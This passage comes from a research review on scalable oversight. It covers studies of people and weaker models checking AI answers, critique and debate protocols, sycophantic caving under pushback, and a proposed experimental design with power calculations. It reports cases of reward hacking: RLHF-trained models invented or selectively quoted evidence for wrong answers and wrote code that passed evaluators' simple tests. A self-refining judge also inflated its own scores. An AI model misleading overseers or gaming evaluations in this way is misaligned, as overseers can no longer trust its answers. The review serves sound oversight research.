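Half of the participants also read a model-written argument for each of the two options before the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, this group was more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the benefit was not significant in the planned test. The model was usually right, so even a 16-point improvement on the questions it got wrong would raise overall accuracy by only four points.

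The researchers list several limits of this study. People recruited online may not have tried very hard, seven minutes may be too short, and participants had no outside sources to check the model against.

### Research that reinforced wrong answers

The second study in *Confirmation bias* gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on similar subjects. For each question, they recorded a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and recorded a second one. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

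Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was 73% accurate and the other group was 74% accurate, so neither beat the deference baseline of 75%.

A separate group of ten people never saw GPT-4's answers and relied on web searches. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 and 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two scored only 50.0% and 58.3%. People who mostly accept the same GPT-4 answers will get similar scores, so the model may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

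Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. One participant found no evidence against a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong.

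The researchers interpret the increase as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a false answer. But only 12 of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and the easiest web pages to find on those questions may mislead both people and models. If so, some of the increase could have occurred even if participants had done the same research without seeing the model's answer.

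The research questions may have failed because many of them were poor. For the 12 wrong answers, specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with research questions did worse than the group without them. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. The researchers had also changed the instructions, so the bonus may not explain why the difference disappeared.

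The researchers limit their conclusions to simple methods and two-option questions, and say the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They also say they know of no published test in which human judges supervising a frontier model did better with an oversight protocol than when the model simply chose an answer and argued for it.

### Approval and accuracy

An overseer's approval of an answer is different from the answer's accuracy, and training can raise one without the other. Suppose that a model is right with probability *a*, and that the overseer approves right answers at rate *t* and wrong answers at rate *f*. The total approval rate is

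*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

It rises if the model becomes more accurate, but also if its wrong answers become more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training has the second effect. They trained two small models, one to answer two-option QuALITY questions and one to write programs. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

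People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY had three minutes and access to the story, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. Approval rose after the training, but accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training (%) | Error rate after training (%) | Rise in approval of wrong outputs (points) |
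|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 18.3 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and that the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

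The 2026 ICLR blogpost *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argued that faults in the training code may explain much of this result. The code cut the stories so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. It also left the story out of the reward models' input entirely. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could favour only answers that sounded right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

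The critics reran the training for one of the three settings, QuALITY with general preferences. They gave both a newer model and the reward model the full story, and let the newer model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup.

They then went back to the shortened stories but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. This weakens their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the earlier reward hacking. If it had been, going back to the shortened stories should have made the reward hacking return. The choice of model or the reasoning step must also matter.

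According to the post, the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, because people who evaluate answers often have limited information too. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics respond that the paper never mentions these restrictions, and that the judges in the earlier study had other ways to check an argument.

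The post weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models more misleading, since developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. It does not overturn the findings about the evaluators, because it did not repeat the human study. The people who judged the QuALITY answers could read the story and still approved many more wrong answers after the preference training. The post also accepts that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. In a critique-and-revision experiment, then, an overseer's preference for the revision does not show that it is more accurate.

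### Repeated revision toward a judge's approval

Revision can also raise a judge's approval without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored and commented on an essay, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same criteria, without knowing which version they were reading.

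With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. The annotators saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as a judge. The inflation was clearest when the author and judge saw the same earlier rounds, and was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds.

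GPT-4 showed less inflation, and its human scores were rising in the later rounds. Both models are old, so the effect may differ in size in current ones. In the newer *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, criticism reduced reward hacking, but that study trained the models, whereas Pan and colleagues changed only the text in the conversation.

### Checking a critique or trusting it

In 2024, CriticGPT provided the main early evidence that critiques help human overseers. But comparing code reviewers with and without its critiques doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed beyond the critic, because a reviewer who copied every good critique would have improved too.

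*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined whether judges check a critique or just trust it. The judges were weaker models, not people. A stronger model proposed and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model independently agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The judge then decided whether the solution was right, and the researchers compared its verdict with an automatic check.

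The performance measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, and so penalises deference. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it identifies none of the wrong ones.

The table shows the improvement from adding the critic and how often judges did some checking of their own when they reached the correct verdict.

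| Stronger model and judge | Task | Improvement in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, without critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

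In the three pairings that improved, judges kept checking the work after reading the critique. In the other two, they checked less often and tended to summarise the critique. Gemini and the larger Qwen pairing improved mostly because the judge rejected wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted, while Opus 4.5 improved mostly by accepting more correct ones.

One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching network of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposed program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge then derived the minimum itself, tried three points with a requested sum of 3, found that the sum had to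 be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that mentioned a special rule for zero. The program contained no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection. An overseer's written checks can therefore look thorough even when the overseer has not examined the answer.

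In the three pairings that improved, the judges were more willing to check, and the critic was also clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had little or no such advantage. Because the two differences occurred together, five pairings can't show how much each one matters. The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit. With the later rebuttals removed, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time.

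Elasky and colleagues caution that the improvement for the larger Qwen pairing shrank when they used a simpler prompt for the judge, and that they chose problems with answers a program can verify. It isn't known whether people would respond to critiques as the better judges did. Many people could check the tree with three points once someone had shown it to them. The freelancers who researched law and surgery had a harder job, because the material they received gave them things to look up but didn't reduce the question to a calculation they could finish in a minute.

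## Choosing models, questions and controls

A skilled overseer can look useless if the model rarely changes its answers. Even random objections can seem useful when the model gives up only wrong answers. To avoid both mistakes, experimenters have to measure the overseer, the critique and the model's response separately.

One experiment can do all three. The researchers collect questions with reference answers and store a model's first answer to each, including its reasoning. An overseer reads every stored answer, records whether it is right, and writes a critique of any that seems wrong. Experts then decide which critiques are sound. Finally, the researchers resume each conversation from the stored answer several times, each time adding a different message or none, and check the model's final answers against the reference answers.

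Most of the parts exist in published studies, but the complete design is a proposal drawn from their results.

| Part of the experiment | Status |
|---|---|
| Reference answers hidden from the model and the overseer | Established |
| Separate cave and correction rates | Established, though some tests still omit one |
| Stored answer replayed with the message removed | In use in a few recent studies |
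| Overseer's verdict scored against the reference answer | Established in research on debate |
| Expert-annotated errors | Available as datasets; using them to sort critiques is a proposal |
| Five kinds of message, crossed with right and wrong first answers | Proposal; published studies cover some of the combinations |
| The same recorded critiques sent to several models | Proposal; researchers already do this with scripted pushback |
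| Models screened on separate questions | Standard in statistics; a proposal for oversight experiments |

The simplest control, a replay without pushback, is not yet routine. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* compares its own test with 14 earlier sycophancy tests, and only about half of those had even a partial version of this control.

### Which models to test

Researchers might choose a model because it responds well to critique. Such a model makes differences between critics easier to detect, since a useful critique will probably improve its answers. If its accuracy rises more with one critic than with another, the first critic's messages probably contained more that the model could use. The result doesn't show that other models would use them too.

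A company that wants to know whether its reviewers can supervise the assistant it has deployed should test that assistant with the same instructions, tools and reasoning settings, so that the result applies to the system people use. But the test won't show how much of the result comes from the assistant's training, because developers rarely publish enough about that training.

Testing checkpoints from several stages of one model's training can show when its response to critique changed. Sibling models are a poor substitute because they can give in to critique on different questions. The same message can even have opposite effects at different stages, so a result from one stage can be a poor predictor of the result at another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which did not study critiques, compared answers from 12 checkpoints with and without a request for citations.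 The request lowered the estimated rate of fabrication from 9.04% to 0.77% in base models but raised it from 34.18% to 73.70% in post-trained ones.

Even with 741 checkpoints, Huang and Cai could locate changes but not identify their causes. To support a claim about a training recipe, researchers also need several independent runs of it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) lists seven checkpoints from its main recipe but counts only six as independent runs, because the seventh continued training from one of the others.

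### Screening models and fixing versions

If researchers pick a model for its high correction rate, they should measure that rate again on new questions. If ten models all correct 40% of their errors and each is tested on 50 wrong answers, the best of the ten will typically score about 51% by chance. If the researchers choose that model and then try a new oversight method on different questions, a method that has no effect will seem to have lowered the correction rate by about 11 points.

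The list of models should also be final before the main analysis. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* added GPT-6 Astra after the main tests were set, and reported its results but left them out of the statistics that compared models.

Fixing a version means recording the exact model identifier, the date, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the reply limit and, for open models, the numerical precision. Storing the first answers matters even when none of these change. *Room to Reconsider* found that first-answer accuracy differed by up to 0.3 points between runs of the same model on the same questions, because different batch sizes changed a few close decisions.

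Researchers should also report any known training on how a model responds to pushback. *ReCrit* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train models' responses to user criticism. In one of its examples, the model first predicts three peaks in a chemical spectrum. After the user asks for verification, it rechecks the molecule's symmetry and gives the reference answer, five. If an overseer sent the same request to a model trained this way, the overseer might get credit for a correction that the training produced. Companies usually keep such training secret for commercial models, so the best available substitute is to measure how the model responds to a bare challenge.

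### Which questions to ask

The reference answers must not come from the model being tested or a closely related model. If the tested model wrote them, its errors would be scored as correct, and a sound critique that fixed one would be scored as harmful.

A few faulty reference answers can account for a sizable share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference answers are faulty and a model is right 90% of the time. The model will be wrong on about 100 questions, and another 18 of its correct answers will be marked wrong. About 15% of its apparent errors are therefore correct answers, and a model that defends them will wrongly appear to resist correction. Experts should recheck the reference answer wherever it differs from a strong model's answer.

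An experiment also needs enough right and wrong first answers, and enough changes in each group. In their study of attention heads, Chen and colleagues found that a bare challenge changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's eligible answers but only 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's. That left 12 usable cases for Gemma, too few for their analysis. A pilot on separate questions can reveal such a shortage before the main study.

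A test of scalable oversight also needs questions that go beyond what the overseer knows. Researchers can check this by having overseers answer similar questions unaided, and should decide in advance what score is too high. A cutoff set in advance would have made it easier for Bowman and colleagues to defend removing two participants.

When there is no trusted answer key, Marro and colleagues admit a question to their benchmark only if the answer given by the model that wrote it survives criticism from every other model in the pool. A single upheld critique of the question or the answer excludes the question. This filters out ambiguous questions, but an answer that passes may still be wrong, because the available critics may have missed the error.

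### Expert-annotated errors

A reference answer can show that a solution is wrong without showing where. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with expert annotations that confirm that a solution is correct or identify its errors. After the experts removed ambiguous items, it included 222 solutions to medical questions and 382 to difficult science questions. For surgery, experts annotated 2,282 individual sentences.

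Recchia and colleagues tested eight models on two tasks, telling correct from flawed reasoning and identifying the flaw. They scored the first task with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge accepts most correct solutions and few flawed ones.

| Material | Correct or flawed: best model (F1) | Correct or flawed: experts (F1) | Identifying the flaw: best model (%) | Identifying the flaw: experts (%) |
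|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80 | 34 |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77 | 60 |
| Arguments with the right verdict for a wrong reason | not tested | not tested | 40 | 26 |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87 | 87 |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82 | 85 |

A judge can correctly reject a flawed solution without finding the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the errors. In an oversight experiment, an overseer may likewise reject a wrong answer for an invented reason, and researchers who record only the verdict would not see that the critique was unsound.

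With annotations, researchers can write a sound critique from the known flaw and check whether an overseer's critique identifies the same flaw. They can also use the test results to choose a weak judge and a stronger model to supervise. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest of the eight models on several tasks.

The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and some already matched the experts, so a team working with current models would have to measure the gap again. People or models introduced many of the flaws on purpose, and such flaws may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The grader's identity is also uncertain, because Recchia and colleagues call the model that compared error descriptions Claude 3.5 Sonnet but print the identifier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

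### Pairs that differ by one flaw

Two solutions usually differ in length, style and many details, so it is hard to know what made an overseer prefer one. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by pairing experiment plans from published machine learning papers with copies that each had one added flaw. The most common kind of flaw changes a second factor along with the one under study, so the result could be due to either. A typical plan is about 1,050 words, and the edit typically changes 2% of the text.

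The benchmark has 1,858 such pairs. Models see each pair twice, once in each order, and get credit only if they choose the sounder plan both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately but only 43% when both had to be right, which shows how much the order of presentation affected its choices. Models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it gave more detail or followed common practice.

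An overseer normally sees one answer, without a nearly identical one to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan alone, accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points, and the best model reached only 68.8%. A test of overseers should therefore show each person only one version of a pair, with half seeing the flawed version and half the sound one. The share who reject the flawed version is the hit rate, and the share who reject the sound one is the false-alarm rate. Because the versions are otherwise identical, topic and style can't explain the difference between the two rates.

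Overseers in every condition should also receive the same information about how common flaws are. Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the two plans was flawed raised their accuracy, so an oversight method could seem to work merely because overseers learned from its instructions that there was an error.

The human review of the benchmark illustrates the problem with answer keys. Among the pairs they examined, reviewers confirmed the flaw in 93% of those that at least two of three strong models had solved, but in only 66% of those that all three had missed. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid. A researcher who kept only the questions that strong models fail would therefore have a much larger share of doubtful questions than the full benchmark does.

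### Five messages after the first answer

In the main part of the experiment, each stored answer goes through five versions of the same conversation, or arms:

| Arm | What the user writes before asking for a final answer |
|---|---|
| No message | Nothing |
| Neutral message | A remark that does not dispute the answer |
| Bare challenge | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" |
| Sound critique | The same challenge, then a description of a real fault |
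| Unsound critique | The same challenge, then a description of a fault that does not exist |

Every arm uses the same request for a final answer, in the same position, and the same reply limit. For the neutral message, researchers could use Huang and Cai's sentence, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." Gupta and colleagues added the same sentence to an objection to check whether extra words alone had an effect.

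Both critiques begin with the bare challenge because an opening phrase can have its own effect. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that models abandoned right answers because of the phrase "you previously evaluated incorrectly" rather than the critique that followed. Without the phrase, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned no right answers, but each had only 20, so the true rate of abandonment could still have been as high as about 14%.

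The critiques should not name a final answer. If they must, the experiment needs an extra version of the bare challenge that names the same answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) similarly uses the same wrong option for a given question in all of its misleading conditions. It also reports refusals and unreadable replies separately, so they count as neither resistance nor yielding.

The arms apply to both right and wrong first answers, so an unsound critique can produce a correction and a sound critique can apply to a right answer. For example, if a model says that February 1900 had 29 days because 1900 is divisible by four, a critic might wrongly object that 1900 is not divisible by four, and the model could then change its answer to 28. A model might also answer 28 at first because it thinks 1900 is not divisible by four. Given a sound critique, it should correct its reason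 and keep its answer.

Serious errors in the reasoning behind right answers seem to be rare. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. Most of the others repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or reached a conclusion that did not depend on it. Researchers should expect to find few useful cases where a sound critique is made of a right answer, and should report those cases separately.

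For initially wrong answers, the added effect of sound content is

*c*<sub>sound</sub> − *c*<sub>bare</sub>

where each *c* is the correction rate in that arm. For initially right answers, the harm from unsound content is *k*<sub>unsound</sub> − *k*<sub>bare</sub>, calculated from the cave rates. In an invented example, the results are:

| Arm | Correction rate (%) | Cave rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
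| No message | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral message | 5 | 2 |
| Bare challenge | 25 | 12 |
| Sound critique | 55 | too few cases |
| Unsound critique | 30 | 22 |

The sound critique seems to raise the correction rate by 53 points compared with no message, but 3 of those points come from receiving any message and 20 from learning that the user disagrees. The critique itself adds the other 30 points. Some of these may come from its length and detail, since an unsound critique adds 5 points over disagreement alone. The sound critique's advantage over the unsound one is therefore 25 points, though this figure would be too high if the unsound critique misled the model away from the right answer. It is best to report both the 30-point and the 25-point differences.

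*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a close published match, tested notes with and without a rationale on questions where advice could easily sway the model. With its own earlier reasoning in view, the model corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers after a note that only named the right answer, and 71.4% when the note also gave a true rationale. It abandoned 1.9% of its right answers after a note that only named a wrong answer, and 20.5% when the note also gave a false rationale. The rationale therefore added 48.1 percentage points when it was true and 18.6 when it was false. Every note named an answer, so these figures don't show what a critique would add to a bare challenge.

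To match sound and unsound critiques closely, researchers could prepare two wrong versions of a solution, one with an error in step 2 and the other with an error in step 5. A critique of step 2, worded identically for both versions, is sound for the first and unsound for the second. The reverse is true of a critique of step 5. The researchers would have to write the solutions themselves, so they should repeat part of the test with the model's own errors.

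### The same critiques for several models

When each overseer works with a different model, their results can't be compared directly. Recorded critiques solve this, because the researchers can send all of them to every model. The correction rates might then look like this:

| Model | Critiques by overseer X (%) | Critiques by overseer Y (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 55 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 35 |

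With either model, the correction rate is 15 percentage points higher with overseer Y's critiques than with X's. But if X had worked only with model 1 and Y only with model 2, X would have looked better, with a rate of 40% to Y's 35%. If Y's advantage had appeared with only one model, the value of the critiques would depend on the model, and an average across both models would hide that.

A critique refers to a particular answer, so all the models being compared must start from the same one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two models they compared on open-ended questions received different objections, because the program that wrote the objections was given each model's own answer. This may explain part of the difference between the models.

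Planting the same answer in every conversation removes this difference but makes the situation less natural. The planted text should include the full reasoning. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of wrong answers when no earlier answer was in view, but only 23.3% when the model's reasoning was there. The study also found that replaying a correct answer in full protected it whether the text appeared as the model's own or as a quotation. This makes planting answers a more credible method, although other studies have found that the apparent author matters.

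### Scoring the overseer before the revision

Before seeing any revision, the overseer should record whether the first answer is right, how confident that judgement is, and where any fault lies. The revision gives the overseer new information, so a verdict made after seeing it no longer measures the same skill. Researchers can use the early verdicts to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that do not depend on how readily the model changes its answer. They can also compare the verdicts' accuracy with the deference baseline.

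Research on debate already scores judges in this way. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used language models to judge stronger models on nine tasks and compared the judges' verdicts with known answers. They also had each judge answer without help. In one condition, a single stronger model tried to persuade the judge. When that model argued for the answer it believed, the judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. A high score in that condition would have reflected the stronger model's accuracy rather than the judge's ability to check it.

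Kenton and colleagues also had the stronger model argue for the right answer and then, in a separate conversation, for the wrong one. This balance makes deference easy to detect, since a judge who always agrees with the model is right exactly half the time. It also makes the test harder than normal use, where the model is usually right.

### How many questions the experiment needs

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the researchers want 80% power to detect a rise in the cave rate from 10% under a bare challenge to 15% under an unsound critique, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of initially right answers needed in each arm is roughly

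*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two cave rates. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, *n* is about 680. If the model gets 70% of its first answers right, this takes about 970 questions per arm.

Those questions also produce about 290 wrong answers. When the correction rate is around 40%, that is enough to detect differences in the rate of at least about 11 percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,530 wrong answers, or 5,100 questions. The experiment is therefore much better at detecting harm to right answers than small benefits to wrong ones. Harder questions would reduce this imbalance by producing more wrong answers.

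Published results have similar margins. In *Room to Reconsider*, Qwen3-4B's estimated gain from a bare challenge was between 2.9 and 8.5 points, based on 1,000 questions. With 500 questions, the estimate for OLMo-2 7B ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6.6.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that each arm uses different questions. Repeated replies to one question are not independent. If any two of these replies have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 of them contain about as much information as two independent answers. Repetition can't replace more questions, but it is still useful. As Gupta and colleagues explain, a model may cave in 20% of its replies to a question, and a test that uses only its most likely reply may miss this.

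Paired replay puts every stored answer through every arm, so the same 970 questions serve all five arms, whereas separate groups would need 4,850 in total. The required number may also fall, because only questions with different outcomes in two arms contribute to the comparison between them. If the model abandons 7.5% of its right answers only after the unsound critique and 2.5% only after the bare challenge, about 310 right answers are enough, or roughly 450 questions. Researchers then need a test for paired data, such as McNemar's test, which compares those two percentages.

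The number of overseers needs to be calculated separately from the number of answers. If ten overseers judge 97 answers each, a comparison of two training courses for overseers has a sample size of ten, however many answers each overseer judges.

Five arms also allow ten comparisons for right answers and ten for wrong ones, some of which will look significant by chance. The researchers should name the one or two comparisons that matter most before collecting the data, and report any later change. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, for example, publishes results from both its registered analysis and a corrected one. Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models by 25.5 points in the registered analysis and 39.5 in the corrected one.

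### What each claim requires

| Claim | Controls and measurements it needs |
|---|---|
| The message caused the model to change its answer | No-message and neutral arms, starting from the same stored answer |
| The content of sound critiques improved the answers | Sound critiques compared with bare challenges and with unsound critiques, all on the same wrong answers |
| The model can tell sound critiques from unsound ones | Both kinds of critique, with right and wrong first answers |
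| The critique was worth its computing cost | The resampling baseline |
| The overseer can find errors | A verdict before revision, on right and wrong answers, with the stated fault checked by experts |
| Oversight is better than accepting every answer | The deference baseline, on the same questions |
| One oversight method produces better critiques than another | Overseers assigned to methods at random, and the resulting critiques replayed to the same models |
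| A stage of training changed the response to critique | Checkpoints from before and after that stage, with the same planted answers and critiques |
| The result applies to a deployed product | The exact deployed version and settings, with conversations that resemble its normal use |

Few studies need every row. A company choosing between two review procedures for one product can leave out the checkpoints, and a researcher studying only how models respond to pushback does not need human overseers.

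### Costs and limits

With 970 questions, five arms and 20 replies in each, the experiment requires 97,000 replies per model, far fewer than the roughly 760,000 replays in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. People's time is likely to be the larger problem. If an overseer spends 20 minutes on each answer, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers did, judging 970 answers once takes more than 320 hours. Experts must then read the critiques and decide which are sound. A smaller study could send only some of the questions to people, but it would detect only large differences between overseers.

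Replaying recorded critiques also removes the back-and-forth between overseer and model. A live overseer can read the model's reply, notice an evasion and ask a better question, but a recorded critique is fixed in advance. The design therefore measures the value of a single critique, and studying longer exchanges requires a separate trial with live overseers.

Planting a single flaw in each research plan makes the overseer's job easier than it would be in practice. Ebadian and colleagues regard their scores as optimistic because real plans can have several weaknesses that affect one another, and some disputes can be settled only by running both experiments.

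A more serious limit is that experts have to confirm the reference answers and sort the critiques, so the experiment can only use questions that some people can answer reliably. Success on such questions is only indirect evidence about work that nobody can fully check.

Finally, the five arms can't show whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, since it could recognise all of them. Placing some of the same critiques in long, realistic conversations would be a partial check. If the results differed greatly, that would be a reason not to apply the experimental rates to everyday work. Similar results would be weaker evidence that the rates do apply, since the model might have recognised the realistic version as a test too.
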